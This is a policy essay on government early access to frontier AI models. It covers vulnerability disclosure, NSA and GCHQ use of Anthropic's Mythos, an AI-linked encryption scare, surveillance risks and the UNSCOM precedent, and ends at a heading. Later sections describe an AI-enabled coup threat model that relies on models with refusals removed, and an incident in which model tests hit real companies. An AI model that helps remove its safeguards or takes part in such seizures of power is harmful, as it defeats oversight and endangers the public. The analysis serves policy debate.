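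Knowing about a software flaw before the public does can be harmless, and many repairs depend on it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, since publishing sooner would help attackers. The danger is much greater when the people who could fix the flaw don't know about it. The NSA's EternalBlue tool relied on such a flaw, called a zero-day vulnerability. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it.

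Agencies defend keeping software flaws secret for long periods by arguing that nobody else is likely to find them. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stock each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris analyzed publicly reported bugs that same year and estimated 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate models that can search software for flaws by themselves. If several companies have such models, a flaw that one model finds is presumably much more likely to be found again, which weakens the case for keeping it secret.

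### When companies tell the state first

In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was giving American intelligence agencies information about bugs in its products before it released the fixes. US officials told Bloomberg that this let the government exploit software sold to foreign governments, and that Microsoft did not ask how agencies used the tips. Microsoft's spokesman confirmed the early sharing but said its purpose was to help the government start assessing and reducing risk earlier. The evidence for exploitation is weaker than the evidence for sharing, since it rests on unnamed officials and Bloomberg identified no particular break-in. Microsoft already knew about the bugs, so each head start should have ended when it released the fix.

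A Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021 requires companies that supply network products in China to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. It also restricts researchers from publishing details before a fix exists and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used all over the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software, but did not promptly tell the ministry.

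*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service whose hackers have broken into many foreign networks. This shows that the service can get the reports, but not which attacks used them. Microsoft argued in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-day vulnerabilities was probably a result of the rule, which had been in force for its first full year. The timing fits, but those groups may also have been getting better at finding flaws themselves.

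In 2025, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to some participants in its early-warning programme for security companies, those in countries that require companies to report flaws to the state. It had investigated whether a leak from the programme had helped Chinese hackers. American AI developers now voluntarily give their own government early knowledge, and the United States, unlike China, has a published procedure that is supposed to favour disclosing flaws.

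### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

That procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which US agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw so it can be fixed or keep it for spying. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The government published the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), after the EternalBlue attacks. The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

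The Equities Review Board has members from ten departments and agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. A White House official chairs it, and nobody from outside the government has a seat. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and perhaps has the most to gain from secrecy, runs the secretariat that handles the board's paperwork.

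A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. It notifies the secretariat and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to say so and to agree or object.
3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to settle the matter among themselves.
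4. If they can't, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the answer is disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the answer is secrecy, the board looks at the flaw again each year.

For defense, the charter tells agencies to consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a fix. Agencies also consider how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement, whether another method would work, and how much it would damage relations with companies and foreign partners if it came out that the government had known.

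The exceptions create a problem for AI testing. An agency can keep a flaw out of the normal process if a sensitive operation or a partner agreement, including a nondisclosure agreement with a private company, restricts what it may do with the flaw. The agency then keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. The detailed rules are in a classified annex. A purchase can have a similar effect. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the technical details.

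Public reporting on the process is thin. The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary, and Congress later required the government to report some totals. The first total made public showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of those had gone through the process in earlier years, so the government had probably known about them for some time. The totals do not include the number of flaws the agencies kept secret.

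At a hacker conference in 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, argued that the NSA's stockpile of software flaws was smaller than most people thought. When he asked the audience to guess its size, most guessed hundreds and nobody guessed dozens, according to Fortune (2016). The NSA also said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. But Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the agency often used flaws for its own attacks before disclosing them. The NSA could therefore disclose most of the flaws it reviews and still have a long time to exploit them first.

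### Flaws found by a model

Suppose an NSA tester uses an unreleased model to search some common web software and finds a new bug. The charter appears to cover this bug as it would any other flaw a government employee discovers, even though a model did the searching.

The answer changes if the developer's own staff find the flaw and tell the government. If they have also told the software's maker, the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process treats the flaw as publicly known and the process does not apply, even though the flaw stays usable until people install a fix. If they have told only the government, in confidence, the exception for partner agreements could apply. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure requirements on early access and does not mention the process. Terms meant to protect developers' secrets could make it easier for an agency to keep flaws in other companies'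 products secret.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography at all. It suits flaws in products whose makers can repair them, but a mathematical weakness has no such maker. The process also doesn't cover techniques for finding flaws. If testing shows the NSA that a certain way of prompting a model finds flaws quickly, each flaw the agency later finds might go before the board, but the technique would not.

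The number of flaws is also a problem. The head of Anthropic's red team said that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. If the board spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 flaws, it would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 forty-hour weeks, and its charter has it meeting monthly. Agencies would settle most cases before they reached the board, but somebody would still have to assess each flaw, and nobody would be fixing it in the meantime. Google found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). Such flaws are urgent to repair and also attractive to spies.

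In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the United States needs to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations now that models find so many. One sensible change would be to disclose every flaw a model finds by default and require an agency to justify each one it wants to withhold, which would leave the board with only a short list to review. This would also fit the evidence on rediscovery, since a flaw that one model found in an afternoon is unlikely to stay secret for long.

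### Gold Eagle

The administration's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse could do part of this job, since it is meant to confirm flaws and rank them for repair. Executive Order 14409 gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with the NSA and others, and the White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the participants as the White House, CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, and open-source groups and infrastructure operators that the government did not name. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on vulnerabilities and does not order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

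Gold Eagle's record since then is hard to judge, because public reporting has covered its plans and membership but not how many flaws have been repaired. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. A hospital with two IT staff can't work through thousands of warnings, so a reliable ranking would help them choose where to start.

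A ranked list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be as helpful to an intelligence agency as to the people repairing them. The order does not require the NSA to send its findings to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It also does not forbid the NSA from using flaws that others have reported until a fix is ready. A published rule on both points would make it much easier for companies to trust the clearinghouse.

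### The encryption episode of 2026

The best test so far of how a government handles knowledge from unreleased models involves encryption. The main events took place within about a week, and the timeline of the earlier ones depends on a single journalist's account.

- June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption designed to withstand a quantum computer. No existing quantum computer can break today's encryption, but cryptographers expect that a large enough one could.
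- Summer onwards: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private conversations to the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.
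- Some time before December: The administration asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.
- 30 November: Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat in practice. This work is separate from the secret findings.
- 2 December: The NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the notice, which cited "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed. In a statement the same day, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the first being the National Cyber Director's office, saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to switch.
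- 3 December: NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods but did not name the ones affected.
- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

The two companies added that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards and had "always existed". They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

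Outsiders still don't know which methods the weaknesses affect or how badly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings weaken some standards or defeat them outright. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed but could not give details. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of methods that protect most web traffic. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a common elliptic-curve standard, was "broken".

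Cryptographers call any attack that beats the expected difficulty a break, even if nobody could carry it out. The best publicly known attack on P-256 needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A hypothetical attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take some 40,000 years to complete it. Such a break would alarm experts, yet it would be consistent with the official assurance that there is no immediate threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

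### Responsible coordination or private advantage

The private conversations gave the NSA a head start of about ten to 23 weeks on the public warning, depending on when in the summer they began. But VandeHei says those conversations were about fast progress, and the companies date the discovery of weaknesses only to "recent months", so the NSA may have known about the weaknesses for much less time. In another sense the head start has not ended, because the public knows only that there is a weakness, while the government presumably knows what it is.

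The case for responsible coordination is fairly strong. Publishing the mathematics before people had moved to new methods would have given it to every hostile intelligence service, and some officials already feared that China might steal the work. By June, the government was publicly promoting the replacement. VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies expected, whereas an agency trying to prolong its advantage would probably have delayed it. The agency also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Most importantly, the NSA told people to stop using the vulnerable methods, which an agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would not have done. Matishak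 and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency told operators of sensitive systems to remove several of these methods, including some that secure ordinary websites.

The other reading is that a code-breaking agency had a private advantage for months. No source reports that the NSA used the findings to read anyone's messages. The worry is that it could have, since it had a reason to want the knowledge, large computing resources and no published rule against using it. Even a general warning that more computing power might work would help a code-breaking agency decide where to spend its budget. A request to pause that keeps dangerous mathematics away from China also keeps it away from the public.

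Soghoian raises the more serious possibility that the NSA found the weaknesses long ago and kept them secret. Had it disclosed them then, the world could have had years for an orderly migration. Only people with access to classified information can know whether this happened. The British centre's description of the discovery as "new" is slight evidence against it, but the centre is part of GCHQ, which is itself a code-breaking agency and would be unlikely to reveal that the weaknesses were already known.

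Both readings have some historical support. In the 1970s, the NSA already knew of a powerful code-breaking technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, when IBM researchers found it while designing an American encryption standard. The researchers kept it secret at the agency's request until academics rediscovered it around 1990, but the standard they built resisted it, so the secrecy did ordinary users little harm. By contrast, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, as a standard, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 pointed to an NSA backdoor in it. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) conclude that this revealed a weakness in NIST's process at best and "nefarious intent" at worst.

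Both readings could be true. The cybersecurity side of the NSA could have coordinated a careful warning while the signals intelligence side exploited the same reports where it could. An investigator would want to know who received the companies' reports and when, and whether the NSA kept them from its signals intelligence staff. Access logs and records of what the agency tried to decrypt after the reports arrived could show this. It would also help to know whether anyone put the weaknesses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and whether the companies had wanted to warn the public sooner. Most of this evidence is classified, so the NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees are best placed to check it.

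If the mathematics is eventually published, outside cryptographers could check for themselves how much computing power an attack would have needed in the summer of 2026. If it was more than any agency could have obtained, the NSA had no practical way to exploit the weaknesses the companies reported. If a large government data centre could have completed the attack in a week, the dates Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding would matter a great deal.

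## How testing access turns into intelligence and military use

The NSA would have found it hard to keep the encryption findings from its own codebreakers, because it has spent a decade bringing its defenders and spies closer together. In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive side into a separate agency. Instead, in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive directorate with the one that collects foreign communications. It set up a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but that works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

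It makes sense for one agency to handle both defence and spying, because people who break into networks for a living know what defenders tend to miss, and defenders see new kinds of attack that spies want to understand. But this means a model provided for defensive work reaches an agency, and sometimes the same staff, with an interest in using it for spying. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, so the officer who decides which models the government should see first runs two organisations that would like to use them.

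### Five uses for one model

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common brand of internet router. An agency could use the model, or the flaw, in several ways:

- **Testing:** staff record that the model found the flaw, how long it took and how much help it needed.
- **Defensive use:** staff look for the flaw in the government's own routers, fix it and warn the manufacturer.
- **Foreign espionage:** staff use the flaw to copy messages that pass through a foreign ministry's router, and try to stay unnoticed for as long as possible.
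- **Offensive cyber operations:** staff use the flaw to shut the router down or damage the equipment behind it. In the United States this is mainly Cyber Command's job.
- **Domestic surveillance:** staff use the model to collect or search information about people in their own country. They may not need the flaw at all, since the model can sift messages that the agency already holds.

News reports often use "offensive" for both espionage and sabotage. Governments routinely spy on each other and mostly tolerate it, whereas disabling another country's power grid could start a war. Both can begin with the same break-in, because a spy who can read files on a power company's computers may later be able to shut those computers down.

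### From test to operation

A test can become an operation through a series of small steps, most of which look reasonable when an agency takes them.

The agency first asks for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and an operator who wanted to attack a foreign network would ask for the same thing.

Staff then build software around the model to give it tools, divide the job into stages and check its findings. Much of the skill lies in building this software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how British departments used frontier models to look for flaws in government code, and concludes that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. An agency that gave a model back after 30 days would keep the software and a team that knew how to get results with it. It could then plug in the next model, or the same one once it went on sale. Cyber Command is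 building infrastructure to let its operators switch between models, and its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that these could include a "made-in-China" one.

The tests also become more realistic. When UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview, its practice networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, and it planned to build harder practice networks. Testing on harder networks is a good way to measure danger, but it is also close to how a spy agency would rehearse a break-in, especially if the practice network copied a real one in Tehran.

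By then, the network the model connects to may be the only technical difference between a test and an attack. A contractor's setup mistake turned Anthropic's cybersecurity tests into break-ins at real companies.

Permission separates testing from operations, and an agency can limit that permission to a specific purpose. When the NSA's red teams, the staff who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, lost access to Mythos in June, an official explained that their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. DiMolfetta took this from a post by The Economist's defence editor, so it is third-hand, but it suggests that the NSA tracked which teams could use the model and under what authority. People outside the agency can't see whether anyone enforces those limits.

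### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA's use of Mythos is the best-documented example, although most of the documentation consists of journalists quoting people they don't name.

In April 2026, two unnamed sources told Mitchell that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said the agency was among the roughly 40 recipients, most of which Anthropic had not named. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over limits on military use. It wasn't clear what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other recipients were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

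CISA, whose job is purely defensive, didn't have the model. It may have been too disorganised to get it quickly. Mitchell reports that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and that its acting director had told Congress its resources were "more limited than I would like". There is little evidence that the government put spying ahead of defence. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access too.

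Bloomberg then reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* notes that the officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. The testing could have been defensive, since the American government runs on Microsoft products, but so do many foreign governments. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency reportedly used the model first on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then for offensive work.

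The report of offensive work came from the Financial Times in early June. Its sources said that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help staff use Mythos and adapt it for specialised purposes. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) cites two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Some headlines made stronger claims. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the NSA is already using the model for offensive operations, while Curry reports that the agency is beginning to explore them. According to all these accounts, it is not known whether the engineers took part in live operations or only helped with setup and customisation.

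The role of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA matters for the company as well as for the government. An engineer who adapts a model and trains its users is doing roughly what any supplier of complicated equipment does, but one who sits beside an operator during a break-in is taking part in it. Anthropic may not learn much from these engineers about how the NSA uses the model, because staff with security clearances generally can't tell uncleared managers what they see.

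There are also signs that the NSA wanted to use Mythos in its work, not just test it. The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, Mythos was therefore supposedly the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved supplying it. An agency that only wanted to test a model could have done so on the developer's machines, so the concern about chips suggests regular use.

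Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of export controls on Anthropic's newest models, according to two unnamed people cited by DiMolfetta. One said that some analysts had learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. The other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The NSA therefore seems to have had Mythos under more than one set of terms, none of them public.

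In August the New York Times described the NSA's use of the model as experimental. Current and former officials told the paper that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This account is more cautious than the June report, even though it came later. It also leaves unclear whether the NSA was evaluating the model on copies of the foreign networks or on the real ones, which would be reconnaissance.

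That month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made his remark about wanting access to "all the models", one of the few on-the-record comments from anyone at the agency. According to Defense One, he added that the agency was "going to take advantage of that" and that humans would always check that its use of AI complied with the law. He did not say which models the NSA was using or for what.

The defensive use is the best supported, because Senator Warner and a US official have both described the tests on classified networks. The offensive use is likely, since separate reports in two newspapers suggest it and breaking into foreign networks is a large part of the NSA's job. But no public evidence shows that the agency has used Mythos to enter a particular foreign network or has used it on Americans' communications.

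### British intelligence and the AI Security Institute

Mitchell's April report on the NSA also mentioned that the agency's British counterparts "have said" they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute. Mitchell didn't name the counterparts or say when they made the statement, and gave no further details.

The obvious candidate is GCHQ, which, like the NSA, does both spying and defence, the latter through its National Cyber Security Centre. "Access" could mean that the centre's staff read the institute's results or helped with its tests, which would be unremarkable. It could also mean that they used the model to look for flaws in British systems, or that GCHQ's spies used a model that Anthropic had supplied for testing. The sentence fits all three readings, and nothing else on the public record shows which is right.

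The institute is open about its links to intelligence. According to its website, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, and some of its policy and operations staff come from "the national security community". Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would probably strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had already spoken of a "deepening partnership with the national security community" in a statement Computer Weekly printed. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's roughly 100 employees include people from the intelligence agencies, and it works with those agencies to prepare for new threats.

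A tester needs people who know how real attackers work, and many of those people have worked for GCHQ. Critics think the UK institute has gone further than testing requires. In February 2025, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected that the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence, despite the models' security weaknesses.

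The public record shows the institute moving from testing into defensive use. Specialists from the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre helped nine government organisations scan their public code with frontier models over a month. The UK government reports that participants made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. One was a flaw that would have let an outsider run programs on a machine behind an important digital service by posting a carefully written comment on a website. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Since the code was public, an attacker with the same models and a similar budget could probably have found many of the same flaws.

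That project would be hard to object to, but the same specialists could help GCHQ scan foreign code in much the same way. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, has said the agency is embedding agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, in its operations. Her remarks, which CyberScoop reported, were mainly about defence.

If the intelligence agencies do use models that the institute received for testing, developers that supplied versions with reduced safeguards may have provided more access than they realised. The institute could clear up much of the doubt by publishing a short statement of who may use the models it receives and for which purposes, without revealing anything about particular operations.

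### The case for letting intelligence agencies use the models

In May, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the NSA should have the most capable hacking tools, saying "it would be insane not to do that, right?" He said the government's "real computational brains" are at the agency. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. Himes belongs to the opposition party and his committee oversees the NSA, so loyalty to the administration doesn't explain his support.

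Timing is part of the case for agencies using a model before its public release. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could sharply change the threat from hackers within months. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* noted that the best open-source models were less than a year behind the leading ones. If a hostile state will have similar tools by next summer, an agency that waits for public release loses part of a short lead.

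Espionage can also protect people. An agency that has broken into a foreign hacking group's computers may learn which hospital or power company the group plans to attack and can warn the victim. Staff who have used a model against well-defended networks can give better advice on how to stop such attacks than staff who have only read the model's benchmark scores. And if a government may lawfully break into a foreign network with tools its programmers wrote, it doesn't obviously lose that right when a model writes the tools.

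These are good arguments for supplying the NSA with capable models, but much weaker ones for doing so through a testing programme. Himes was talking about access to hacking tools, and the government can buy those under a contract that states what they are for. It has already bought other models that way, and Cyber Command's plan to use whatever model works best, whoever made it, doesn't depend on testing access. Keeping the purchase separate from the test would delay the agency by a few weeks at most, unless the developer refused to sell. Using the tester's copy would make a big difference only if the developer refused, which is also when it would be hardest to defend.

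Supporters can also point to the rules that already govern military hacking. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command would know in advance about the hospitals and schools in a target country and would check that a model followed its operators' instructions. He ruled out releasing a tool without a human in control. Those are reasonable commitments, but the command is still testing how much human oversight to require. A model that can attack many networks at once will also make it harder to maintain any rule that requires a person to approve each step.

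### Surveillance that nobody outside can check

A shortage of analysts has often been the main protection against mass surveillance. An agency could record millions of messages, but its analysts could read only a small fraction. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September that volume had "always been a problem" and that AI could help analysts sort far more material much faster. He was talking about foreign intelligence, but when the NSA collects foreigners' communications, it also collects messages from Americans who write to them, and a tool that searches the whole collection searches those too.

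In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) objects that secrecy keeps plaintiffs, independent auditors and the people affected from examining or challenging such uses of AI. If a model invents a connection between two people and an analyst believes it, those two may never learn why an agency took an interest in them.

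In 2013 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge by Amnesty International and others to a foreign surveillance law, because the challengers couldn't prove that the government would intercept their communications. The government didn't have to tell them whether it had. Anyone who wanted to challenge an AI system's analysis of their messages would face the same obstacle, and would also have to find out that the system existed.

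Most of this objection applies to any capable model, including those already on sale. Early access makes the problem somewhat worse because outsiders can't measure the error rate of a model they haven't used, or ask sensible questions about a capability they haven't heard of. Once the model is public, researchers can test how often it makes things up. But they still can't see what an agency does with it, so waiting for release would solve only a small part of the problem.

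### A few officials with a tool that nobody else has

A more speculative objection concerns the power of the officials who control the model. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that seizing a country illegally has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse to shoot and officials who could refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group might manage without them. One route to a coup they describe is exclusive access, in which a few people control systems much better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, planning and designing weapons.

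Early access creates this danger only if the unreleased model is far enough ahead to overcome the defences of courts, legislatures, other agencies and the rest of the armed forces. Mythos Preview could find software flaws faster than experts, but finding flaws doesn't by itself let anyone control a country. Forethought is mostly concerned about future systems that could replace whole teams of skilled people.

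The lead also has to last long enough for someone to use it. The government's head start of up to 30 days is very little time to plan and carry out a coup, but it could be enough to break into many networks and leave hidden ways back in, which would still work after everyone else had the model. If AI progress keeps speeding up, a month's lead will give a larger advantage than it does now.

The group also has to be small and able to act unobserved. By June, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so the NSA was far from the only holder. The developer always has the model first, often for months, and Forethought worries about company executives as well as heads of state. Early access for a government can therefore reduce the concentration of power by letting a second institution see what the company has. This works best if that institution answers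 to more than one person. Giving the model to CISA as well as the NSA would improve the country's defences, but both agencies answer to the president. The order gives no access to Congress or the courts, which don't.

Finally, the model has to comply with the plotters' requests. A version that refused to help with an illegal seizure of power would be much less useful to them, but testers routinely receive versions with the refusals removed. This premise seems the easiest to address. A developer could give testers a version that will write attack code against a practice network but keeps its other refusals, and could log every request. Both safeguards would be difficult to maintain once the weights were on the agency's own machines, where staff could train away the remaining refusals.

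Some of these premises don't hold today, so the argument gives little reason to deny the NSA a model like Mythos Preview. It more strongly supports deciding now who may use much stronger models and who keeps the records, because the officials who get such a model first may not want to agree to limits later.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN weapons inspections in Iraq are a precedent for mixing inspection with espionage. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check everything except the nuclear programme, which the International Atomic Energy Agency handled. UNSCOM had few experts and no spies of its own, so it borrowed staff, equipment and intelligence from governments, above all the United States.

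In the mid-1990s, the inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out where Iraq was hiding things from them. The units that helped hide weapons documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about how they moved and communicated could be used to find him as well as the weapons.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had gone much further. According to The Washington Post, American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment among the inspection teams to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The services had hidden some of the equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras. Scott Ritter, an American and former chief inspector, complained that his government had taken over the listening operation for its own purposes.

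By then the inspectors had already left Iraq. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors resume work until November 2002. Espionage was only one cause, and may not have been the main one. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years and had stopped cooperating with UNSCOM before the newspapers reported the spying. But Iraq had also accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports showed it was at least partly right. This made it much harder for the inspectors' defenders on the Security Council to demand their return.

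The intelligence agencies also lost a major source of information. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had relied heavily on the inspectors for information and had no human sources of their own on Iraq's weapons after 1998. In 2002, after four years of poor information, the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The UN staffed the body that replaced UNSCOM with its own employees instead of inspectors on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give the inspectors tips but could not use the inspections to gather intelligence for themselves. An AI testing body could adopt the same rule. The NSA or GCHQ would tell the testers how hostile states attack networks, and the testers would warn the agencies about dangerous models and flaws that need fixing, but would not share the model, its reduced-safeguard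 version or the software built around it.

Anthropic's situation differs from Iraq's because the NSA uses Mythos to spy on other countries, not on Anthropic. Anthropic sends engineers to help, so it plainly doesn't feel betrayed. The Iraq precedent applies more directly to a developer that supplied a model only for safety testing, or to one from a country on the NSA's list of targets. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years even though it was legally required to admit them. Developers have no such obligation to UK AISI or CAISI, so one that loses trust in them can stop sending models.

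## How early access becomes leverage over developers

A developer is free to stop sending models to government testers only if it can withstand how the government might respond. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for declining to participate and disclaims any licensing requirement. But the administration also controls exports, buys a lot of software and has a say in which customers get a covered model early. In 2026 it used each of these powers on AI companies.

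### How a voluntary programme can bind

The NSA can label a model a covered frontier model without its developer's consent. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who called the test "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". The label carries no penalty, but ignoring it could expose a developer to expensive lawsuits. If a developer declined the government's review and criminals then used its model to shut down a hospital, the victims' lawyers would ask why it had declined. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that once most of an industry joins a voluntary framework, the framework tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects from a reasonable company.

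The order also lets officials help choose the trusted partners, who get a covered model before the public does. Developers and their best customers would both like those customers to be chosen, which gives both a reason to keep officials happy.

The strongest pressure comes from powers that don't depend on the order. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Through procurement, the government chooses which companies it buys from. The order's promise not to create a licensing system covers only the section on model reviews, so it doesn't affect these powers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. RUSI argues that early-access status can help a developer win government business, which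 gives the developer a reason to grant access even if it dislikes the programme.

Officials can gain leverage over developers without threatening anyone if they show once that they will use these powers. They showed this ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The June directive

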